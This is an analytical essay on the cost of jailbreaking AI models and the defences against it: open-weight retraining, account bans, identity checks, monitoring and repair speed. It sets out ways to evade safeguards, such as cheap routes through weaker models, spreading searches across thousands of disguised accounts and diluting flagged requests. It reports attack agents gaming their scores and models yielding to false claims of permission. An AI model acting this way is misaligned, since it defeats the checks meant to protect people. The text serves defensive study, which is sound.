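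All these attacks need white-box access to the target, which the major companies don't give to customers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what it would cost to break the classifiers on a leading commercial model. The results are more worrying for a business that screens its own service with an open-weight safeguard, since an attacker can download the same safeguard and work on it privately.

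The agents also invented little fundamentally new. Most of their progress came from combining parts of earlier methods and adjusting the settings. *Claudini* treats this result as a lower limit on what agents can do and attributes it partly to the experimental setup, which required them to run a complete attack to test each idea. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The agents did much worse without the library. The team scored programs by their loss, which measures how far an attack is from forcing the target to produce a chosen text, so lower is better. Opus 4.6's best loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only one basic method and internet access. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. These agents therefore depended heavily on earlier human research. That dependence offers little protection against white-box attacks,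 because the methods are public. It may offer more against attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because the UK AI Security Institute withheld its code and some of the details.

People also had to supervise the work. After about 95 rounds in one run, Opus 4.6 began to exploit the scoring rules, which improved its score in development but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that achieved a low loss without producing a better attack program. In another run, it looked at a competing agent's solutions and tried to build on them, so the team had to stop it and restart from an earlier point. Someone has to set a goal that is hard to cheat on and keep some test cases hidden from the agent.

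### Models that refuse to attack

Safeguards on the attacking model could, in principle, limit automated attacks. *ATTCK-R* (October 2026), a study of long jailbreaking conversations, reports that most of the models its team tried refused to act as attackers. Some of Llama-3.3-70B's refusals broke the format that the attack program needed, so the program couldn't continue. In other cases, the model kept to the format but never made a real attempt, and the two models had long, pointless conversations. Better instructions made these conversations less common, but not by enough, and the team ended up using only Qwen-3 models as attackers.

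Llama-3.3-70B is two years old, so its failures are weak evidence about the latest commercial models. But other researchers have also taken steps to keep attacker models from refusing. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models before using them, and the tests of Anthropic's models used attackers that were already uncensored. OpenAI also used an internal model without the usual refusals in some of its attacker experiments.

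Refusals seem less of an obstacle when the task looks like research. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both wrote attack programs for *Claudini*, which involved coding and measurement rather than talking another model into giving harmful help. A developer would find it hard to block such work completely without also blocking researchers who test defences. An attacker might not need a commercial model anyway, because the open-weight Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.6, with a loss on new test cases of 0.24 compared with 0.26 for Opus.

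Refusals still make attacks harder if they force an attacker to use a weaker model. According to the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, an attacking model that scores 86% on the exam succeeds on 31% of requests against a target with the same score, while one that scores 80% succeeds on 18%. Someone who can make more attempts may be able to compensate for the lower success rate.

### Copying skilled labour

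When an AI system replaces a person, the cost of a non-scalable attack usually remains proportional to the number of targets, but the cost of each one falls. The total cost is

C(N) = F + N × (h + c)

where F is the fixed cost, h is the human labour for each target and c covers computing and everything else. Suppose an attack takes an hour of skilled work at $60 and $1 of computing for each target. Leaving out the fixed cost, attacking 1,000 targets costs $61,000. If AI takes over the human work and the computing then comes to $2 for each target, the total is $2,000. Attacking 2,000 targets still costs twice as much, so the attack doesn't meet Herley's definition of scalable, but it is about 30 times cheaper.

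A lower cost can make an attack profitable. If a criminal earns an average of $10 per attempt, each attempt loses $51 when it costs $61 but makes $8 when it costs $2. Attackers who used to concentrate on a few rich victims could then afford to tailor attacks to ordinary people.

Cheap labour also makes it easier to choose victims. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then has to find signs that are 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If AI makes each attempt 100 times cheaper, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the signs need to be only five times as common.

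AI systems increase the supply of labour for attacks as well as lowering its price. Herley points out that two billion internet users can't all face a persistent human attacker, because there are nowhere near that many attackers. AI safeguards hold partly because of a similar shortage of people able and willing to break them. But an attacker who has a capable model without refusals can run as many copies as the available computing power allows.

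But a per-target cost can still limit an attack, even if the labour is almost free. Herley describes how criminals who steal bank passwords struggle to turn them into money, because banks can reverse most transfers. They need accomplices to pass the money on before the bank notices, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Recruiting accomplices, rather than stealing passwords, therefore limits the business. Checking answers and replacing banned accounts could limit attacks on an AI model in the same way.

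Herley's argument applies to people who want a profit. Someone who wants a biological weapon may need help with only one project and may not care whether the attempt pays for itself. That person gains little from attacking thousands of targets cheaply. The greater danger in that case is that an AI system could supply skills the person lacks and couldn't hire anyone to provide.

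## The cheapest route: weaker models, open weights and false pretexts

Someone who lacks a skill can get help from any AI system that has it, and will probably choose the one that is cheapest to misuse. The work factor for a given kind of help is therefore the lowest cost among all the routes to it:

work factor = min(cost of route 1, cost of route 2, …)

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally useful for a task, and breaking their safeguards costs $60, $300 and $15,000 respectively. The work factor is $60, the lowest of the three. If C's developer strengthens its safeguards until breaking them costs $150,000, the work factor is still $60. But if only C can do the task, the same change raises the work factor from $15,000 to $150,000.

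FAR.AI's prices for commercial models have a similar spread, and Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker who fails with one model could "shop around" for another. The other model may be less capable, though. An attacker who uses it then has to make up the difference, perhaps by paying an expert or spending months learning. So the cost of a route has two parts:

cost of a route = cost of breaking the safeguards + cost of making up for what the model can't do

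The table gives the cheapest route in the example, before and after C's developer improves its safeguards.

| Usefulness of A and B | C costs $15,000 to break | C costs $150,000 to break |
|---|---|---|
| As useful as C | $60 (A) | $60 (A) |
| Less useful, and the difference costs $20,000 to make up | $15,000 (C) | $20,060 (A) |
| No use for the task | $15,000 (C) | $150,000 (C) |

In the middle row, C's developer has added $135,000 to the cost of breaking C, but the attacker pays only $5,060 more. The capability gap between C and the other models limits how much protection C's safeguards can provide, and that limit falls whenever a weaker model improves.

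If the company still offers it, an older version of the same model can also be easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tested the predecessors of three of their models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so an attacker with their toolkit would gain nothing by going back to those versions. But the expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so an attacker seeking biological help would have done better with the older model.

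Attackers can also combine routes. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) describes training open-weight models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading one. If the cost of making up the gap fell in proportion, the $20,000 in the example would fall to $12,000. Model A would then cost $12,060 in total, less than Model C cost even before its developer improved the safeguards.

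### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can attack it on their own computer. The developer can't ban the attacker, limit attempts or patch the copy. The attacker can also retrain the model, which no jailbreak of a commercial system allows. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that safeguards had improved much less for models whose parameters attackers can alter.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models kept their safeguards after being altered. They used nine kinds of alteration, some malicious and some ordinary retraining for harmless purposes, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and alteration. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted only alterations that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general exam. This condition matters because an attacker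 can easily ruin a model, as when the team maximised harmful answers without regard to ability and one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with that condition, at least one alteration raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Most of the models were small, with up to eight billion parameters, but two larger ones were no more resistant. With 64 training examples and 30 trials, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93.

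Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences against this kind of retraining, and none withstood the full-strength attacks. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help when a customer weakens the safeguards by accident, but a determined attacker has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

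A defence against retraining also does little if the attacker doesn't need to retrain. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got round two such defences without retraining. Their attacks raised the success rate from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, using at most 96 settings on the largest model. The minimum-cost rule therefore applies within a single model as well as between models.

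None of these budgets is large, and only one person has to pay, because whoever removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered version. Everyone else then only has to download it.

### Removing the knowledge

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models knew much less about the filtered topics than an unfiltered model did, and performed about as well on unrelated ones.

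O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. These models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. The researchers say attackers can usually undo earlier defences within several hundred steps, which makes this an improvement of more than tenfold.

The improvement looks smaller when measured in money. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. By the same calculation, removing a defence that fails after 300 steps would cost about $3. Retraining a larger model would cost more, and the attacker also needs suitable text. But the experiment shows only that undoing the filtering takes more than about $100 of computing, an amount hardly any attacker would find prohibitive.

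The filtered models could also use dangerous information well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents could read them directly, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply for facts, but it is less convincing if the attacker needs help to understand or combine what the documents contain.

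Refusal training makes safeguards harder to break, whereas filtering forces an attacker to make up for what the model can't do. That work is harder to avoid by rewording a request, so filtering is probably the more promising approach for open-weight models. However, the evidence still comes from small models and mostly from multiple-choice questions about facts. Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking, because the knowledge a hacker needs overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

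Even a perfect filter on one open-weight model would leave attackers free to use the others. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag leading commercial models by six to twelve months, and Hossain and colleagues estimate several months, though both rely at least partly on research from 2024. If the lag is still about that long, a commercial model's safeguards can protect a new capability for perhaps a year before attackers can get it from a model without effective safeguards.

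### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who needs a commercial model can still practice on an open-weight one. They can develop a jailbreak there, where failed attempts have no consequences, and then try it on the commercial model. This works only if the jailbreak transfers.

Transfer can be useful even when it is unreliable. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 works on a commercial system, but one in 50 does among those that have already worked on the copy. An attacker who tests candidates on the copy first then makes an average of 50 attempts where the company can see them, instead of 10,000. The computing bill may not fall, since the attacker still has to test the other candidates on the copy, but the company has 200 times fewer chances to notice.

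A practice copy usually lacks the commercial system's private classifiers, so an attacker can use it to practise getting past a model's refusals but not the whole defence. In the *Claudini* experiment, the agents transferred only a search method, and they still needed white-box access to the new target to run the search.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about a well-defended commercial system. The team, from Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks from bounty hunters, professional red-teamers and academic papers on 25 harmful biology requests. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's latest classifier. The failures apparently included precomputed strings from the 2023 gradient attack, which attackers had hoped would transfer.

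Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much better, getting past the classifier on 92% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model. Anthropic's staff ran this attack's search against the company's deployed classifiers, so its success doesn't depend on transfer. The result suggests that the countermeasures Anthropic developed after the UK AI Security Institute's disclosure hadn't made the classifier itself resistant to a new search, though they may have made one easier to detect.

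FAR.AI's results also suggest that transfer depends on the defences, since none of the universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini were universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because companies fix the ones that circulate widely, though the underlying idea may still work in a new form. Rehearsal therefore probably prepares an attacker well for weakly defended systems but poorly for the best-defended ones. Neither study measured this directly by developing attacks on a copy and counting how many worked elsewhere.

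### The jailbreak tax

Breaking the safeguards may also make a model less useful. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this loss with questions whose answers they knew. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy of those answers with that of the original model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

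If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals didn't affect the result.

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks they tested. The 92% loss that Gleave mentioned was the worst case, in mathematics, and other attacks caused almost no loss. Attacks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes. The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. The tax was no lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones, which suggested that it might persist as models improved. However, retraining a model to remove its refusals barely reduced its accuracy, so the tax gives little protection to open-weight models.

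Zhu and colleagues' results are more worrying. They tested their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think, and only about 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Like Gleave, they advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax.

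The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. The 92% loss came from an attack in which another model rewrites the question, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test any attacks like that. Most of their jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, which stronger models were better at reading. Zhu's team also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. Both teams found that some attacks cause almost no loss, and an attacker can choose any of those that get past the safeguards.

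That condition still matters on a well-defended system. The closest competitor to Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 84% of requests past the classifier on two of three models and reduced the model's ability by 10% to 14%. Some complicated codes also got through fairly often, but reduced ability by about a third. An attacker who can't run the best search may therefore still lose a substantial share of the model's ability.

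The tax also compounds over a long project. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each right 90% of the time without a jailbreak, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.9^10, or 35%. With a 2% tax on each step it falls to 28%, with a 7.7% tax to 16%, and with a 33.1% tax to 0.6%. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues in which the model carried out a longer task on its own, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. But an attacker who can check each step and try again would lose much less than the ten-step calculation implies.

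The tax affects an attacker's choice of route only if it makes the stronger model worse than the alternatives. It didn't in these tests, where the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 on average on all five sets of questions. An attacker who can afford to jailbreak the stronger model would usually do better with it.

### Plain claims of permission

All these comparisons assume that the attacker needs a jailbreak, but records from real attackers suggest that many don't. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, described prompt logs that criminals and other hackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. Talos found no sophisticated disguises in the logs. Usually, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

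One user asked for help with a network attack tool, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model objected only after it had built the basic tool. The user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. Another user planned to send messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model described the plan as close to phishing, then dropped its objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers.

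Some refusals held. Several models asked for proof of authorisation, and one refused to attack a live website without written permission. But the operator who requested that attack got help with password attacks in other conversations by claiming to own the site. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking hacker find flaws in messaging apps, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which worked quickly. In at least one case, the resulting AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. This illustrates the minimum-cost rule, since the first model's refusal only delayed the attack.

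Lack of skill held these users back more than the safeguards did. The operator who claimed to own the site tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) also reports that skilled hackers benefited most, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. The novices had broken the safeguards with almost no effort, but the model could not fully make up for their lack of skill.

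Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected or how often the models complied, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and more careful attackers may behave differently. They also concern hacking, where a security tester with permission may make the same request as a criminal. The conversation doesn't show who owns a server, so a company would need something like an identity check to find out. A claim of permission is much less plausible from someone who asks for help with a nerve agent.

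Tests of sophisticated attacks can miss this route entirely. Half of FAR.AI's harmful requests were technical ones chosen because they were hard to present as innocent, and the other half were plainly harmful. This makes the grading cleaner, but it leaves out ambiguous requests like those hackers made in the Talos logs. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore cost more than $14,200 to break in FAR.AI's cyber test and still give useful help to a criminal who adds one false sentence to a request.

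A tester measuring the work factor for a kind of help should therefore start with a plain request, then add a false reason, and then try weaker and uncensored models. If any of these works, an attack on the best-defended model that takes more effort can't raise the work factor. It can only measure how much that model's safeguards would matter if the easier methods stopped working.

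## Costs that cheap computing does not remove: accounts, detection and repair

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack it in private and needs little besides computing power. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, so it can also force an attacker to use up accounts, verified identities and time. Faster chips and cheaper AI agents don't directly supply more of these.

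### The price of accounts

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that beat Anthropic's classifiers, took 660,000 queries and cost $330 on accounts that were exempt from bans. An attacker with ordinary accounts would also have to replace the ones the company banned. Suppose the attacker sends Q queries at a cost of c each, the classifier flags a share f of them, the company bans an account after B flags, and a new account costs a. Then

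accounts needed = Q × f / B

total cost = Q × c + a × (accounts needed)

If the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, the search produces 330,000 flags. If the provider bans each account after 50 flags, the search uses up 6,600 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts cost $33,000, 100 times the query bill. Adding this cost to the query bill raises the margin from 0.07 to 6.7 for an attacker with $5,000.

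If automation cuts the price of an account to $0.10, the 6,600 accounts cost $660 and the margin falls to 0.2. The protection therefore lasts only while accounts stay scarce. The table gives the cost of the accounts under other assumptions.

| Price of an account | Ban after 10 flags | Ban after 50 flags | Ban after 500 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $165,000 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| $0.10 | $3,300 | $660 | $66 |

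All of these input values are invented. OpenAI says its own thresholds differ between products and change over time. It is plausible that half of the queries would be flagged, because the search by Davies and colleagues looks for test inputs on the edge of being blocked, meaning that some of its candidate attacks get them past the classifier and others don't.

An attacker can also use extra computing to reduce the number of accounts needed. When flags are rarer, each query yields less information on average, but each flag may yield more. If the classifier flags a tenth of the queries instead of half, the average reply carries 0.47 bits instead of 1, so an ideal search needs about 1.4 million queries instead of 660,000. These set off about 141,000 flags instead of 330,000. The accounts then cost about $14,000 instead of $33,000, while the query bill rises by less than $400. A real search would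 be less efficient, but making more queries with a lower flag rate would probably still reduce the number of accounts needed.

### Charging for every request

A company could instead make every request take more computing work, whether or not it looks suspicious. Engineers once hoped to stop spam this way. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a computer should have to solve a puzzle for each email it sent. The puzzle would take some processing time to solve but very little to check, and the delay would hardly trouble ordinary users.

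Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be in their 2004 paper *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*. They estimated that a spammer's machine cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message, and at that price 2,000 messages a day would bring in $2. Each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000) to keep a machine from sending more than that.

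A legitimate sender's machine sent about 60 emails a day on average, far below the limit of 2,000. But spammers would buy machines that solved puzzles quickly, while everyone else used what they already owned. Even with the best puzzle designs of the time, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest. After allowing for this difference, Laurie and Clayton found that the limit was only about eight times the average legitimate use.

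They also considered spammers who hijack other people's machines for their computing power. With a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each puzzle would then take nearly six minutes, and the limit would be only about four times the average honest use.

Many honest users send far more email than the average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 0.62% sent more than eight times the average and 1.56% sent more than four times. Requiring a puzzle for every email would have been harder on people who switched on their computers just before sending mail, since spammers' machines could solve puzzles all night. Measured by the hour, limits of eight and four times the average would have obstructed 5% and 13% of users. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the requirement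 could work only if there were "many orders of magnitude" between what honest users and attackers could do.

The same difficulty arises with AI. To add $33,000 to the cost of 660,000 requests, a company would have to charge an extra five cents per request. A business that sends a million honest requests a month would pay $50,000 more every month, which is more than the attacker pays for the whole search.

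Honest users bear less of the burden if only suspicious requests require extra work or money. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed this for email, using existing spam filters to decide which messages require proof of work. Bans have a similar effect. If accounts cost $5 and are banned after 50 flags, each flag costs the attacker 10 cents and an unflagged request costs nothing extra.

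But the filter still makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, the business with a million requests a month collects 1,000 flags, enough for 20 bans. The company could limit the share of requests flagged instead of the number, but an attacker could then dilute the flagged requests with harmless ones. Keeping 330,000 flags below 1% of requests would take 33 million requests. At the search's price of a twentieth of a cent per query, those requests would cost $16,500, and probably more because harmless requests get full answers.

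### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit caps how many attempts an account can make in a given time. With one account and a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the search would take almost two years. But if the company bans each account after 100 queries, the attacker already needs 6,600 accounts, and none of them reaches the limit. Rate limits therefore work best against people who can't easily get more accounts. They also delay honest developers who need to run large jobs.

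A limit that customers can pay to exceed does little to stop an attacker with money. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the model returned in July, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance, and from the following week they could pay for it with credits. This limit was presumably meant to ration computing, so it shouldn't count as a safeguard.

Bans make accounts scarce, but an attacker can replace a banned account by opening a new one, buying one from a reseller or stealing someone else's. OpenAI uses several milder penalties first. An account that passes a risk threshold may get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or withdraw its access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts in more serious cases.

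For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI says it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" for ordinary users. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about one answer that slips through. Suppose a project takes 30 exchanges, each with a 5% chance of losing the account. The chance of finishing on one account is 0.95^30, or 21%. A ban slows someone who has only one account, but someone with a spare can continue on that one.

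Many people reach a model through another company's app, which may send all their requests from a single account. Banning that account would punish every user of the app. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person. If a company doesn't supply identifiers, OpenAI has to either punish innocent users or do too little about the abusive one.

OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because some useful security work looks like an attack. False alarms are most likely to affect honest specialists whose work is close to the forbidden area. Stricter safeguards can make this worse. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Allowed requests can also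 take longer, because one of OpenAI's systems pauses a suspicious answer while a second check determines whether to block it.

### Patterns across accounts

A company that judges each account separately will treat 6,600 banned accounts as 6,600 small incidents. Batch-level monitoring is meant to identify them as one campaign. To avoid it, an attacker needs accounts that don't resemble one another. These are harder to get, because thousands of accounts opened with one program are likely to share traces in their payments, connections or writing.

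Suppose that every ban gives the company a 0.1% chance of linking the account to the others and shutting down the whole search. The attacker then has about a 0.14% chance (0.999^6,600) of getting through 6,600 bans, however cheap the accounts are. If disguising the accounts cuts the chance of a link to 0.01% per ban, the attacker's chance rises to 52%. The attacker therefore has to spend money on disguising the accounts as well as on opening them, though AI systems may make the disguises cheaper too.

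Davies and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of records, analysing some during the conversation and some afterwards, and accepting that individual attacks will sometimes get through. OpenAI also looks beyond single requests, because a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful project. But a monitor can't always connect those steps. OpenAI's separate system for detecting when a model acts against its user's wishes can't link API requests that lack a lasting conversation identifier, and a misuse monitor would have the same limitation.

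For honest users, the main drawback of this kind of monitoring is the loss of privacy, because the company has to keep records to compare them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who wants to use Fable 5 has to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Keeping records for longer would help to catch slower searches but would reduce privacy further.

Monitoring also produces false alarms, and even a low error rate can produce many of them. Suppose a company has 100 million honest accounts and wrongly links one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 accounts, to an attack. Even if the monitor also catches all 6,600 of the attacker's accounts, about 60% of the accounts it flags belong to innocent people. Banning every flagged account automatically would harm many of those people, while reviewing the accounts by hand would give the attacker more time.

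### Payment and identity checks

A company can also make accounts harder to get. If it requires a payment method, the attacker needs thousands of cards or bank accounts that don't obviously belong to the same person. If it requires proof of identity, the attacker needs thousands of people or convincing forgeries. At $50 per verified account, the 6,600 accounts in the example would cost $330,000.

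Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check that the company uses for some capabilities and in its routine account reviews. Individuals have to present a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

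Identity checks probably stop a simple program from opening thousands of accounts. But an attacker might pay people to pass the check, or buy or steal accounts that have already passed, since an account can change hands after the check. Better forgeries would also lower the price of getting a verified account, so identity checks aren't completely protected from progress in AI.

For honest users, the main drawback is again the loss of privacy. A contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't keep copies or train models on the data, though its staff can view the records when reviewing an appeal. Some people will fail the check because of a blurred photograph or an expired document, and those without an accepted document can't pass.

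The lack of an identity check can also cut off legitimate users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Ordinary users didn't get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

### Trusted access

Because strict checks are a burden, companies may reserve them for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI has a larger programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, with a basic tier (Blue) and a more permissive one (Red). These schemes make access harder for attackers to get, because they need an identity or an organisation that the company will approve.

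To join OpenAI's trusted cyber access program as an individual, a security researcher needs a paid plan and has to pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID and the kind of customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a physical security key that holds a login credential nobody can copy to another device. An applicant with bad intentions can buy a key, so this requirement mainly makes approved accounts harder to steal.

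Approved accounts need this protection because they can do much more. In OpenAI's tests, Astra under the ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a software flaw, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks by security testers, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced hacking, so someone who stole a Blue account would still face considerable restrictions. OpenAI has been more cautious in practice. According to its current help page, Blue members get the ordinary safeguards on Astra and need Red access for fewer refusals.

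An attacker could also get the same help through a trusted account. If someone can obtain a suitable one for $2,000, the work factor for whatever it allows is $2,000, even if a search with ordinary accounts costs $33,330. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. Organisations may also be a weak point, because they can attest to OpenAI that their login system resists phishing instead of meeting the requirements for individuals. The protection then depends partly on how well each organisation secures its staff accounts.

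Honest users can be refused access or lose it. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed check or explain why it failed. Members who lose every means of signing in and their recovery keys may lose their accounts permanently. OpenAI once removed some Blue members' access because of a fault in its own verification process, then told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

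### The cost of a day's access

All of these measures raise the cost of finding a jailbreak. Repair reduces what the attacker gets for the money. If a jailbreak costs A to find and works for T days before the company fixes the weakness,

cost per day of access = A / T

A $330 search that gives access for seven days costs $47 a day. The table adds the cost of the example's 6,600 accounts, at $5 each, and shows how many searches an attacker needs for a 70-day project.

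| Jailbreak works for | Cost per day, queries only | Cost per day, with accounts | Searches for a 70-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $330 | $33,330 | 70 |
| 7 days | $47 | $4,761 | 10 |
| 42 days | $8 | $794 | 2 |

Repair multiplies the cost of a long project in this way, but hardly affects someone who needs only an afternoon's help. The table also assumes that each repair forces the attacker to start a new search from scratch. If a small change to the old jailbreak gets around the repair, the next jailbreak costs much less.

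T includes the time the company takes to discover the jailbreak and the time it takes to fix it. Discovery may well take longer. Searching for a jailbreak sets off thousands of flags, but the finished jailbreak gets past the classifier and may set off none. If the company misses the search, it has to find the jailbreak in old conversations or wait for someone to report it.

### How fast companies repair

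The Fable 5 suspension provides one example of a repair with known dates. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

These 18 days are a poor measure of how fast engineers can work, because Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The model was offline, so attackers couldn't use the technique during that time. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If an ordinary repair took 18 days with the model still running, a $330 search would cost about $18 per day of access.

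Blocking 99% of attempts isn't always enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing a useful answer, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist a new search for attacks.

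The repair also affected honest users, because the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so these users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Some of this harm may be temporary, since Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Opus 5. But if attackers can force a new repair every week, a company may have to add restrictions faster than it can refine the old ones.

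Companies also can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity, much as the Frontier Model Forum has. One of Anthropic's scores measures how easily other people could find the jailbreak. The company promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A narrow jailbreak that scores low may keep working much longer, which could suit an attacker who needs help with only one step.

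### When search outpaces repair

Suppose a new search takes S days, and the attacker can't begin it until the company has repaired the last weakness. The share of time during which the attacker has access is

T / (S + T)

If a search takes one day and each jailbreak lasts seven, the attacker has access 88% of the time. If the search takes seven days and the jailbreak lasts one, the attacker has access 13% of the time. The attacker has access more than half the time whenever finding a jailbreak takes less time than the defender takes to discover and fix it.

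An attacker may be able to do better than this by finding several jailbreaks in advance. If a repair blocks one but leaves unrelated ones working, the attacker can switch to another immediately. Access continues without a break as long as the attacker finds new jailbreaks at least as fast as the company blocks them. Cheap computing helps because the attacker can run several searches at once. A broader repair that also blocks the jailbreaks held in reserve would force the attacker to start again.

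Boundary Point Jailbreaking illustrates how hard a broad repair is. Anthropic had developed countermeasures, but a later search by its own staff still got past its classifier. If an attacker can repeat a search after every repair, the main remaining obstacles are the accounts each search uses up and the risk that the company recognises the campaign. In the example, ten searches over 70 days would use up 66,000 accounts, costing $330,000 at $5 each or $6,600 at $0.10 each.

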